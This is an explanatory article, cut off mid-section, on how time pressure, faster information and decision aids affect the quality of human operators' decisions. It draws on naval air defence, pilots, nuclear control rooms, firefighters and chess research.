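# Time Pressure, Faster Information and the Quality of Human Operator Decisions

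## Time pressure, fast information and how decision quality is measured

An operator runs, monitors or approves the actions of a technical system and answers for the result. Pilots, air-traffic controllers, baggage screeners, mission planners and warship air-defence officers are all operators. Psychologists, engineers and armed forces have long studied how well operators decide under time pressure, and whether faster information and computer tools help them. For example, when a radar contact, which navies call a track, approaches a warship, the air-defence officer must judge what the unidentified aircraft is and either treat it as hostile or hold fire.

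*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised studies of US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea. Participants used 18 kinds of evidence, though typically 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Six mattered most: the country the aircraft probably came from, its response to an electronic "friend or foe" query, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial air route, and radar emissions. Participants started with a guess about the type of aircraft and compared each piece of evidence with what that type would normally do. The researchers found no sign that anyone dropped the first guess when the data conflicted with it. Instead, participants interpreted the conflicting data to fit the guess, and in about a third of cases they gave an explicit explanation.

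### Four kinds of speed

"Fast" can describe four different things in the officer's situation, and research on one of them often says little about the others.

The time allowed for a decision is the time until it can no longer affect the outcome. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away will arrive in 100 seconds. According to Fortune (2024), US sailors in the Red Sea have at times had only seconds to decide how to respond to fire from Yemen's Houthi rebels.

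The speed at which information arrives also varies. A neighbouring ship may pass on the aircraft's identity immediately, late or never. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Poland says it nearly fired on Ukrainian MiG-29 during Russian missile incident* reports that Polish forces nearly fired on a Ukrainian MiG-29 during a Russian missile attack in July 2026 because they did not know the jet was flying near the border. In a case like that, an extra minute helps only if somebody uses it to get the missing information.

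Another factor is how quickly a tool produces output. Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm that computes a threat rating for every track, so that a display can list the tracks from most to least threatening. Showing the list sooner does not delay the missile, and the officer still has to decide how much to trust the rating.

Finally, there is the time the officer chooses to take. Someone with 100 seconds available may fire after 15 or after 80.

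A change in one of these can increase or decrease another. If a tool does in one second what used to take an officer thirty, the officer may use the saved time for checking. Or the navy may decide that one officer can now handle three times as many tracks, which leaves less time for each.

### Deadlines, time pressure and chosen time

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) uses a distinction drawn by the psychologists Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but time pressure begins only when the person feels a need to cope with the shortage of time. For practical purposes, time pressure is a limit tight enough to change how the person decides, so a ten-minute limit on a twenty-second task does not count.

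Van der Vegt and colleagues needed this distinction to design an experiment in which clinicians answered medical questions using a literature search engine. In an earlier study with a looser limit, clinicians had taken an average of 6.1 minutes per question, with a standard deviation of 3.1 minutes. The team therefore chose limits of three, six and nine minutes. They expected the three-minute limit to create pressure on 84% of questions and the six-minute limit on 50%. These figures assume that answer times are normally distributed, so that 84% of them are longer than three minutes, which is one standard deviation below the mean. A three-minute limit can therefore put a person under pressure on some questions but not others, so reporting only an experiment's deadline doesn't show how much pressure the participants were under.

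How to calculate time pressure from a shortage of time is open to debate. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compare models that use a ratio, a difference or a relative difference. The choice matters because a ten-second shortage is a much larger proportion of a twenty-second task than of a ten-minute one, even though the difference in seconds is the same.

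People's beliefs about whether they have enough time can also affect their decisions. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks, two that made money over the whole game and two that lost it. The experimenters told everyone to pick each card within two seconds. They told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the task and the other that it usually was not. The score was the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad ones. Students told they had enough time averaged 22.49, and those told they did not averaged 9.14, or roughly 61 good cards against 55. The experiment also varied the actual time per card, but the researchers doubted that this manipulation had worked and set its results aside. The study is therefore good evidence that a discouraging message about time can hurt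 performance, but only weak evidence about the effect of the actual time available.

In that game the experimenter imposed the time. When people choose their own time, the relation between speed and accuracy can look quite different. An officer who recognises an airliner in five seconds will usually be right, but the same officer may spend a minute on an ambiguous track and get it wrong. The fast decisions look better because they were the easy cases. This is no reason to think that cutting the minute to five seconds would have produced the right answer in the hard case. When a deadline forces the same person to answer the same question sooner, errors usually increase, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Deadlines that people set for themselves fall somewhere between imposed deadlines and freely chosen time, since people can usually move them.

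### What counts as a good decision

Decision quality is how well a decision serves its purpose, given what the person could have known at the time, which is different from how well it turns out. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets in the Red Sea and shot one of them down. Task & Purpose reports that Navy investigators concluded the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" under the circumstances. They were judging the captain's reasoning, so their conclusion would have been the same if the ship had missed both jets. Experimenters rarely have an investigation like this to rely on, so they usually give people problems with known answers and count how many they get right.

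The simplest measure of decision quality is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, but it is badly misleading when one kind of case is rare. If 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, an officer who calls every track friendly is 99% accurate but misses all 10 hostile tracks.

Researchers therefore separate misses, where the officer takes a hostile track for harmless, from false alarms, where the officer takes a harmless track for hostile. Liebhaber and Feher give an example of each from the late 1980s, when the crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a threat and the crew of the USS Vincennes identified one where there was none.

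Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, goes one step further. In its standard form, each track leaves the officer with an impression of hostility that varies from case to case. Impressions from friendly tracks form one bell curve and impressions from hostile tracks form another, further up the scale, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the point on the scale above which the officer says "hostile". If H is the hit rate (the share of hostile tracks called hostile), F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve, then

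d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The numbers below are invented. They show one officer judging 100 hostile and 100 friendly tracks under three conditions.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Readier to say "hostile" | 93 | 30 | 81.5% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |

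False alarms roughly double in both of the lower rows, but for different reasons. The officer who is readier to say "hostile" discriminates as well as before, with nine more hits and fourteen more false alarms. That may be acceptable when a cruise missile is on its way. The officer with the lower d′ gets no compensating benefit for the extra false alarms. A deadline could in principle cause either change, and the number of errors alone is not enough to distinguish them. New rules about when to fire can move a criterion, whereas poor sensitivity calls for better information, better training or more time.

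Decision quality depends on timeliness as well as accuracy, since a correct identification is of little use once the missile has hit. In another invented case, the officer has an 80% chance of classifying the track correctly after 20 seconds, and an interceptor fired then has a 90% chance of stopping a real missile. After 70 seconds, those chances are 95% and 40%. If the track is a missile, the early decision saves the ship in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and the late one in 38% (0.95 × 0.4), so the early decision is much better despite being less accurate.

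If the track is a friendly jet, though, waiting does no harm and cuts the chance of shooting the jet down from 20% to 5%. The better policy therefore depends on how likely an attack is and how bad each loss would be. If the two losses are weighted equally, deciding early is better when the chance that the track is hostile exceeds about 31%, and waiting is better below that. Real officers can also take intermediate steps, such as a radio challenge, to gather information without committing the ship.

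When a tool takes part in the decision, researchers also need to measure joint performance, which is the accuracy of person and tool together compared with the accuracy of each alone. Van der Vegt and colleagues review earlier studies that compared people's accuracy with and without a tool. In one, 75 doctors and nurses answered 29.0% of clinical questions correctly unaided and 49.7% with a search system. In another, 23 physicians improved only from 39% to 41%, even though they took an average of 13 minutes per question. The studies used different questions and sources, so they do not show which system was better, but they do show that access to a tool does not guarantee a large improvement in accuracy.

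A search engine doesn't give a verdict, so these studies have no score for the tool alone. That score is essential when a tool does give verdicts. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time alone, a tool is right 90% of the time alone, and the two together are right 82% of the time, the tool has helped the person, but the pair is less accurate than the tool alone.

### Decision aids and the people who supervise them

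A decision aid is a system that gives an operator a warning, a classification, a recommendation or a plan and leaves the final choice to the operator. The display that Liebhaber and Feher proposed is typical. It would label a track's threat as high, medium or low and use bars of different lengths to show how much each piece of evidence raised or lowered the rating. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air-defence personnel. This is encouraging, but an algorithm that agrees with experts may also make the same mistakes.

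Reliance is the extent to which the operator's final decision follows the aid's output, right or wrong. High reliance on a good aid may be what the designers want. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to use the aid's output in place of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. An officer who checks the altitude and the radar emissions and then agrees with the aid has relied on it without showing automation bias.

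The bias can lead to omission errors, such as an officer overlooking an attacker because the aid raised no alert, and commission errors, such as an officer firing on an airliner because the aid wrongly labelled it hostile. Experiments have produced both kinds of error.

Much also depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator must approve each action, a slow response delays good actions as well as bad ones. A system that the operator only monitors and can stop will act unless the operator intervenes, which makes it more than an aid.

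The same arrangement exists between people. A supervisor's power to stop an action is useful only if they can notice the problem, understand it and intervene before the action becomes irreversible, and the Gettysburg case shows how little time they can have. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the cruiser fired both of its missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Its superiors, on the staff of its carrier strike group, had their first sign of trouble at 11:25, when the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile. A voice on the radio then told the ship to stop shooting. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

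### Boyd's claim that the faster side wins

An influential school of military thought treats speed as a weapon rather than a burden on operators. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor, described conflict as a contest between two sides that each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The cycle is widely known as the OODA loop.

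Boyd began with air combat. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, and so change what it was doing before the other pilot could respond. He then generalised this idea in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, arguing that a side wins by keeping up a quicker tempo than its opponent or, ideally, by changing the situation before the opponent can complete a cycle. He reasoned that an opponent facing a situation that keeps changing cannot form a mental picture that fits it, becomes confused, and overreacts or underreacts. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, a guide to Boyd's ideas, summarises the method as changing the situation faster than the other side can understand it, then changing it again.

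The common summary of this, "the shorter OODA loop always wins", is an over-simplification according to INFORMS (2010), the American operations-research society. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, writes in his introduction that Boyd's idea of rapidity includes knowing when to slow down. The essay *Speed versus Quickness* describes a side that keeps the initiative against an opponent with inherently faster loops because it can follow how the opponent reads the situation, while the opponent cannot do the same.

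Even in its careful form, the claim holds only under certain conditions. There must be an adversary who is trying to make sense of events and can be confused by a change of tempo. A missile crew under attack may face one, but a baggage screener looking at a suitcase does not, at least not at that moment. Quicker decisions must also lead to quicker action. If troops need six hours to move, a commander who decides in one minute instead of ten shortens the whole process by about 2%. The faster side must stay accurate enough to confuse the enemy rather than itself, and its units must keep up with one another, which Richards says is difficult because of misunderstandings, disagreements and friction.

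The source of the saved time also matters. Suppose an officer's full cycle takes 90 seconds, including 40 seconds spent judging the track. A better data link that delivers the aircraft's identity 30 seconds sooner shortens the cycle to 60 seconds and still leaves the officer 40 seconds to judge the track. An order to decide 30 seconds sooner also shortens the cycle to 60 seconds, but leaves the officer only 10 seconds for that judgment.

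## What a deadline does to a decision

An officer who gets 10 seconds instead of 40 to judge a track will usually have to decide on less evidence. For decisions between two answers, the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, can be used to calculate how much this reduces accuracy.

### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose the answers are "hostile" and "friendly", and the track really is hostile. The model represents the officer's evidence as a running total that starts at zero and changes from moment to moment for two reasons. A steady drift, v, moves the total towards the correct answer, and v is larger when the evidence is clearer. Random noise of strength s moves the total up or down. The officer says "hostile" if the total first reaches an upper boundary at a, and "friendly" if it first reaches a lower boundary at −a. Errors happen when noise carries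 the total to the wrong boundary. The chance of a correct answer and the average time to reach one boundary or the other are

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

A careful person sets the boundaries far apart. A person facing a deadline moves them closer together, so that less evidence is enough for an answer. Answers then come sooner, but noise settles more of them. With v = s = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

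| Boundary a | Correct | Mean decision time | Percentage points gained per unit of extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pure guess) | 50% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 | 12 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 5 |

Each addition to decision time improves accuracy less than the last. Cutting the average decision time from 1.36 units to 0.76 lowers accuracy from 95% to 88%, and cutting it further to 0.23 lowers accuracy to 73%. A mild deadline can therefore reduce accuracy fairly little and a severe one much more. Whether even the smaller loss is acceptable depends on the stakes, because it more than doubles the error rate.

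The quality of the evidence matters at least as much as the boundary, and clearer evidence can improve both speed and accuracy. If v falls to 0.5 and the boundary stays at 1, accuracy drops to 73% and the average time rises to 0.92. This is why an officer free to choose how long to take can be both slower and less accurate on ambiguous tracks. To get back to 88%, the officer would have to double the boundary and spend 3.05 units on the average track, four times as long as with the clearer evidence.

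The model can also represent bias by starting the total closer to one boundary. An officer who expects an attack can start closer to the "hostile" boundary, which has much the same effect as lowering the response criterion in signal detection theory. If an officer keeps the boundaries wide despite a deadline, time will sometimes run out before the total reaches either one, and the officer must guess or give no answer. Some versions of the model therefore move the boundaries closer together as the deadline approaches.

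These formulas assume two answers, evidence of constant quality and a person who waits for it to accumulate. Researchers have mostly fitted the model to choices that take about a second, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. An officer's evidence tends to arrive unevenly. A reply to a radio challenge can settle the matter at once after a minute of silence, so an extra 20 seconds may make no difference or may decide the outcome, depending on when the reply comes. Officers also choose what to look at next, and they can warn, track or manoeuvre as well as fire or hold. If a deadline changes what people look at, it changes the drift as well as the boundary, and the curve in the table no longer applies.

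### Speeding up, dropping information and changing strategy

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied choices among several options that each have good and bad points, such as a planner's choice between routes that differ in safety, fuel use and travel time. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, which the three published as a journal article in 1988. They started with a computer simulation of ten ways of choosing, from weighing everything to picking at random.

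The thorough method was the weighted additive rule, in which a person multiplies each score by the importance of that attribute, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. The equal-weight rule skips the multiplication. Someone using the lexicographic rule takes whichever option is best on the most important attribute and ignores the other attributes. Elimination by aspects means dropping every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then doing the same with the second most important, and so on until one option is left.

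Payne and colleagues broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them, and measured effort by the number of steps. They represented time limits as caps of 150, 100 or 50 steps. A computer applied each rule to 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They scored accuracy on a scale where random choice got 0 and the weighted additive rule with no time limit got 1. The results below are for four of the rules, in problems that could include an option plainly inferior to another.

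| Rule | Average steps, no limit | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weight | 85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87–88 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Under the tightest limit, all three simple rules did much better than the thorough weighted additive rule. That rule needs about 28 steps for two options with two attributes but 400 for eight options with eight. A 50-step cap therefore often left some options unexamined, and the computer had to take the best it had scored so far. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe pressure it is better to look briefly at every option than to study a few closely.

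For example, one set they later gave to students had four gambles, each with four possible payoffs, and one outcome had a 69% chance. A person who compares only the payoffs for that outcome picks the fourth gamble, which is worth $6.12 on average. The best gamble, the third, is worth $6.42. A person who works out the average value of each gamble in turn and runs out of time after two will choose one worth $3.01.

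The advantage of simple rules has limits, however. With 100 steps allowed, the weighted additive rule still scored 0.80. Of the three simple rules in the table, only the lexicographic rule was clearly better, at 0.90, and only when the weights were unequal. When the researchers removed all plainly inferior options, the equal-weight rule scored only 0.26 with similar weights and 0.18 with unequal ones under the 50-step cap. No simple rule did well in every condition, so people who want to be both quick and accurate have to match the rule to the problem. They also need to know which attribute matters most. An officer who looks only at the electronic "friend or foe" reply is using something close to the lexicographic rule, and will go wrong if the reply is missing or false. The simulation also treats every step as taking the same time, which Payne and colleagues call an oversimplification.

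To test whether people adapt in this way, the researchers gave 16 Duke University students 40 choices among gambles, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot tests, students without a limit had taken about 50 seconds per choice. The payoffs and probabilities were behind boxes on a screen, and a box opened only while the student held the cursor over it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long.

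Under the 15-second limit, the students opened 16.7 boxes per choice instead of 35.0 and spent 0.49 seconds on each look instead of 0.67. They gave 40% of their viewing time to the most likely outcome, up from 37%. They also moved somewhat more often between gambles on the same outcome, as someone using a lexicographic rule would, and less often between outcomes of the same gamble. That last change was small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students changed their search order much more when one outcome was far more likely than the others, which is good evidence that they adapted to the problem but not much evidence about the effect of the time limit.

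The deadline's effect depended heavily on practice. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always taking the gamble with the highest average value, the students scored 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it during the first 20 problems. In the last 20, they scored 0.63 with it and 0.61 without it, so the effect on accuracy had disappeared within a session of 30 to 45 minutes. A baggage screener who sees hundreds of similar cases in a shift may resemble the practised students, while a crew in its first real emergency is probably closer to the students in their first 20 problems.

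Another ten students did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds. They also sped up, and there was weak evidence that they concentrated on the most likely outcome, but the order of their search did not change. Comparing the two experiments, Payne and colleagues proposed that people respond to a shrinking time limit in stages: they work faster, then drop less important information, and finally switch to a different strategy. The sequence is plausible, but it rests on two small, separate groups, and nobody in either experiment went through all the stages as time ran down.

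Anne Edland, Ola Svenson and John Maule describe the same three responses in their reviews of the wider research. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite Edland and Svenson's finding that time pressure can make people search the alternatives less deeply. They also cite an experiment by Peter Wright in which people under heavy pressure used fewer attributes and gave more weight to unfavourable ones. In a Greek study they describe, 34 general practitioners under time pressure asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly. Whether that harms a decision depends on what they leave out. The students given gambles could see which outcome was most likely, but a doctor who skips a question may not know that the answer would have changed the diagnosis.

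Some decisions have no fixed deadline but lead to worse results the longer they take, as when a fire spreads while a commander compares plans. *When time is money* describes a simulation and two experiments on this kind of pressure. The lexicographic rule again did well in the simulation. People mostly, but not always, adapted to this pressure.

Time pressure can also change how much risk people accept. In *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, Lin and Jia (2023) had 38 students choose between a small and a large bet, with one, two or three seconds per choice. The less time they had, the more often they took the large bet. Each bet was as likely to win as to lose, so neither was better on average, and the result concerns risk preference rather than decision quality. Earlier experiments that Lin and Jia review had mixed results. In one, people avoided risk under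 high pressure, and in another they became more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. The evidence therefore doesn't support assuming that a hurried operator will always be reckless or always cautious.

### Pilots in the MIDIS simulation

Operators who are short of time are often also frightened, distracted or tired, and these effects are hard to separate. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* reports experiments in which 42 people made decisions after a mock job interview meant to stress them. Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions, but stress combined with time pressure did affect it. If this holds for operators, a stressed crew with plenty of time may do better than its members fear, and a deadline may remove the time they need to compensate for the stress.

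Christopher Wickens, Alan Stokes and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied stress in a task closer to operators' work. They built MIDIS, a microcomputer simulation of flight decisions. During the simulated flight, the instrument readings changed to match the situation, and from time to time the pilot had to decide what to do.

An earlier validation study, *A Componential Analysis of Pilot Decision-Making*, tested forty student, instructor and professional pilots on decision problems and on their mental abilities. It assumed that different decisions draw on different abilities, such as picturing where the aircraft is, holding several figures in mind or recalling a regulation. The results supported this model to the extent that pilots strong in an ability did well on the problems that required it.

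For the stress experiment, the Illinois team predicted that anxiety, time pressure and high stakes would narrow the range of cues people sampled and reduce their working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. It expected no harm to decisions that depend on directly recalling something well learned. Ten people worked through 38 decision problems under normal conditions, and another ten did so with noise, a second task, time pressure and money at stake.

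The stressed group made worse decisions and was less confident in them. Decisions suffered most on problems that had high spatial demands or required people to combine information from the changing instrument panel, for example to work out which system was failing. As predicted, stress did not affect problems that relied more heavily on remembered knowledge more than others, but contrary to the prediction, the same was true of problems that made heavy demands on working memory.

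The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to time pressure, because the stressed group faced all four sources of stress at once. With only ten people in each group, the pattern across types of problem is also less certain than the overall decline. Still, the pattern suggests that a pilot who has memorised the first steps for an engine fire may be able to carry them out under stress, but may struggle to work out from several moving gauges that there is a fire. A fast decision from memory can also be wrong if the pilot misreads the situation and recalls the steps for a different problem.

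Experienced pilots appear to adjust better to the time they have. In *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit* (Freeman, Cohen and Thompson, 1998), a study of 41 airline pilots, the pilots with the most flight experience diverted relatively early when time was short, and later or not at all when it was plentiful.

### The chance that a control-room crew responds too late

Nuclear engineers who estimate accident risks need to know how likely a control-room crew is to fail to act before the plant reaches a dangerous state. G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed the Human Cognitive Reliability method in 1984 to calculate this probability from the time available.

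The analyst starts with the median time that crews take to complete the task, T½, and adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls:

T½ = nominal T½ × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

A K value above zero lengthens the median and one below zero shortens it. If the crew has a time t in which to act, the chance that it has not responded by then is

P(no response) = exp{ −[ (t/T½ − γ) / η ]^β }

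The constants γ, η and β depend on the kind of thinking the task requires, using categories from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based tasks are so well practised that people do them almost automatically. In rule-based tasks the crew follows a known procedure, and in knowledge-based tasks it has to reason from an understanding of the plant. With the method's standard constants, a crew that has exactly twice the median time available has these chances of not responding:

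| Type of task | γ | η | β | No response at twice the median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 18.9% |

All three curves give 50% at the median by definition. They differ in how many crews take much longer than average, and these slow crews matter to a risk analyst. Allowing twice the median time gives a good margin for a practised action, but leaves almost a one-in-five chance of no response when the crew has to work out what is wrong.

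In a standard worked example, a pressurised water reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew must do it by hand. The median response time is 25 seconds. The analyst sets the stress factor, K₂, at 0.28 for a potential emergency and leaves the other two factors at zero, which raises the median to 32 seconds. The crew has about 79 seconds, or 2.47 times the adjusted median, and the skill-based curve gives a 0.29% chance of no response in that time. Without the stress adjustment, the formula would give about 0.02%. If the analyst classified the task as rule-based and kept the 32-second median, the chance would be about 6%.

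One of the method's main weaknesses is that, far from the median, a modest error in the estimated response time or a debatable choice of category can change the result by a factor of ten or more. The method also uses the same curve for a crew that never notices the problem and a crew that notices but works slowly, although the two would need different remedies.

Above all, the formula counts only missing or late responses, so it leaves out crews that act in time but misdiagnose the fault or break a rule. If managers press the crew in the shutdown example to respond faster, and its median response time falls from 32 seconds to 25, the calculated chance of no response falls by about 0.27 percentage points. But if hurrying also raises the chance of a wrong action by half a percentage point, the plant is less safe despite the calculated improvement. Analysts therefore need to estimate wrong responses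 separately. The speed-accuracy trade-off is a reason to expect these to rise as missing or late responses fall.

In the late 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, the US electricity industry's research body, tested the method's assumptions by timing operating crews in power-plant simulators. The Operator Reliability Experiments, as the institute called them, did not support the use of the skill, rule and knowledge categories to choose between curves. The institute kept the idea of comparing the time available with the median response but replaced the three curves with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of response time follows a bell curve. The revised formula is

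P(no response) = 1 − Φ( ln(t/T½) / σ )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and σ measures how much response times vary between crews. Analysts choose σ partly according to how the cue for action reaches the crew, for instance whether it must act at once on an alarm or wait until a reading passes a limit. At twice the median time, a σ of 0.4 gives a 4% chance of no response and a σ of 0.8 gives 19%. Two tasks with the same average response time can therefore need very different safety margins.

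## When experienced people decide well quickly

In Payne and colleagues' experiment, students choosing among gambles saw every option on a screen and only had to compare them. A fire commander outside a burning building must also come up with the options. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, a favourite and one alternative. The commanders told them that most of the time they had not compared options at all.

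### The recognition-primed decision model

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. Each commander told the story of an incident. The interviewer then went back through it, built a timeline and marked the decision points, where the commander could have acted differently. At each one, the interviewer asked what the commander had noticed, what he had expected to happen and what other options he had considered. At about 80% of the 156 decision points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on the first workable idea, without comparing it with another.

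Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. Experienced people have learned many patterns, and recognising one brings to mind which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. The model has three variants.

In the simplest case, the situation is familiar and the person takes the usual action. For example, a commander who sees a small fire in one room of a house sends a crew in with a hose.

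In another variant, the situation is unclear or stops behaving as expected, and the person has to work out what is happening. One lieutenant took his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. Water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The fire was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed shortly after he ordered everyone out.

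In the remaining variant, the person understands the situation but is unsure of the action, so they imagine carrying it out and look for where it would go wrong. A rescue commander had to lift a semiconscious woman off the metal supports of a motorway sign. He pictured using one harness and then another, saw a problem with each, and settled on a ladder belt. He considered the three options one at a time and took the first that was good enough. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called this satisficing.

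The interviews are good evidence that commanders experience their decisions this way, but weaker evidence of how they made them. The lieutenant at first attributed his escape to extrasensory perception, and the explanation about heat and quiet emerged only when interviewers questioned him. That explanation is plausible, but nobody can check whether those cues made him leave. People may also forget an option they rejected within a second. The 80% figure depends partly on a coding rule. The rescue commander considered three harnesses, and this counts as "no comparison" only because he considered them one at a time. Above all, the figure describes how commanders decided, and the researchers could not measure how often a different decision would have been better.

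### Chess under a faster clock

Chess provides that measure. Computer programs called engines now play much better than any human, so researchers can compare a player's move with the best one available. Players also have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. Most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000 and grandmasters are usually above 2500. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

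1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

Chess players who have only a few seconds per move can still recognise patterns but have little time to work out long sequences of moves. If expertise rests mainly on recognition, a fast clock should hurt experts less than weaker players. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) reported this result. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes their experiment, which compared three masters with three much weaker players in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, and in games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz and the masters' did not. But there were only six players, and a human expert judged the moves. In the slow games, his scores did not separate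 the masters from the weaker players, although the ratings implied that the masters should win almost every time. Scores that missed such a large difference in skill could easily have missed the effect of a faster clock.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) used tournament records instead. Players' results in five-minute blitz games accounted for up to 81% of the variance in their ratings, even though these games allowed less than 5% of the normal time. Good players therefore tend to be good at blitz too, but they may still play worse in it than at normal speed, since the ranking would stay the same if everyone blundered twice as often. The high correlation also doesn't isolate the effect of pattern recognition, because people who recognise patterns well may also calculate quickly.

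In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits tightened, both in online games and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

Van Harreveld and colleagues also disputed Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon's well-known argument that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played only slightly below his usual level when he faced several masters at once and so had much less time for each opponent. Vidulich and Tsang give his Elo rating as 2646 in those games, compared with 2750 normally. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2646 would score about 35% against one rated 2750. Van Harreveld and colleagues estimate that the drop would have moved Kasparov from first to about tenth in the world at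 the time. He still played extremely well with little time, which supports Klein, but he played clearly better with more.

Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared players' first ideas with their final moves by giving them five minutes per position and asking them to think aloud. According to Vidulich and Tsang, both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker one (1836) chose better final moves than the ones they first mentioned, especially in difficult positions. In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker players. Both groups usually changed their minds in difficult positions, where the stronger players kept their first idea 22% of the time and the weaker players 25%.

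The quality of the first idea also seems to depend on skill. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated a 2022 experiment by Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues. In the original, 34 players produced about three candidate moves per position, and their first was on average the best. Time pressure did not affect the quality of the strongest group's moves, but it made the other players' moves worse. Raab and colleagues tested 92 lower-rated players and found no clear advantage for the first idea. Both experiments used the same four positions, so the skill level at which first ideas become reliable is uncertain.

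Vidulich and Tsang provide the most direct test of how time limits affect elite chess players. In 1998 and 1999 the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands added a blitz event, which let them compare how 20 grandmasters played the same opponents at two speeds. Players had an average of three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. A chess engine scored how much worse each move was than the best one, measured in pawns. The grandmasters played an inferior move 20% of the time in slow games and 27% in blitz, and the average size of these errors rose from 0.98 pawns to 1.45. Across all moves, the average loss rose from 0.20 pawns to 0.38, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

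This result contradicts the claim that experts have little to gain from further thought. It is consistent with the weaker claim that recognition lets experts act quickly and well, because a grandmaster's move after seven seconds is still far better than most people's after an hour. Klein's model also allows for further thought, since imagining an action and looking for flaws takes time.

### Why quick moves are better and hurried moves are worse

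Another set of chess results seems to point the opposite way. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and compared moves by the same player in the same game. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of matching the engine's first choice.

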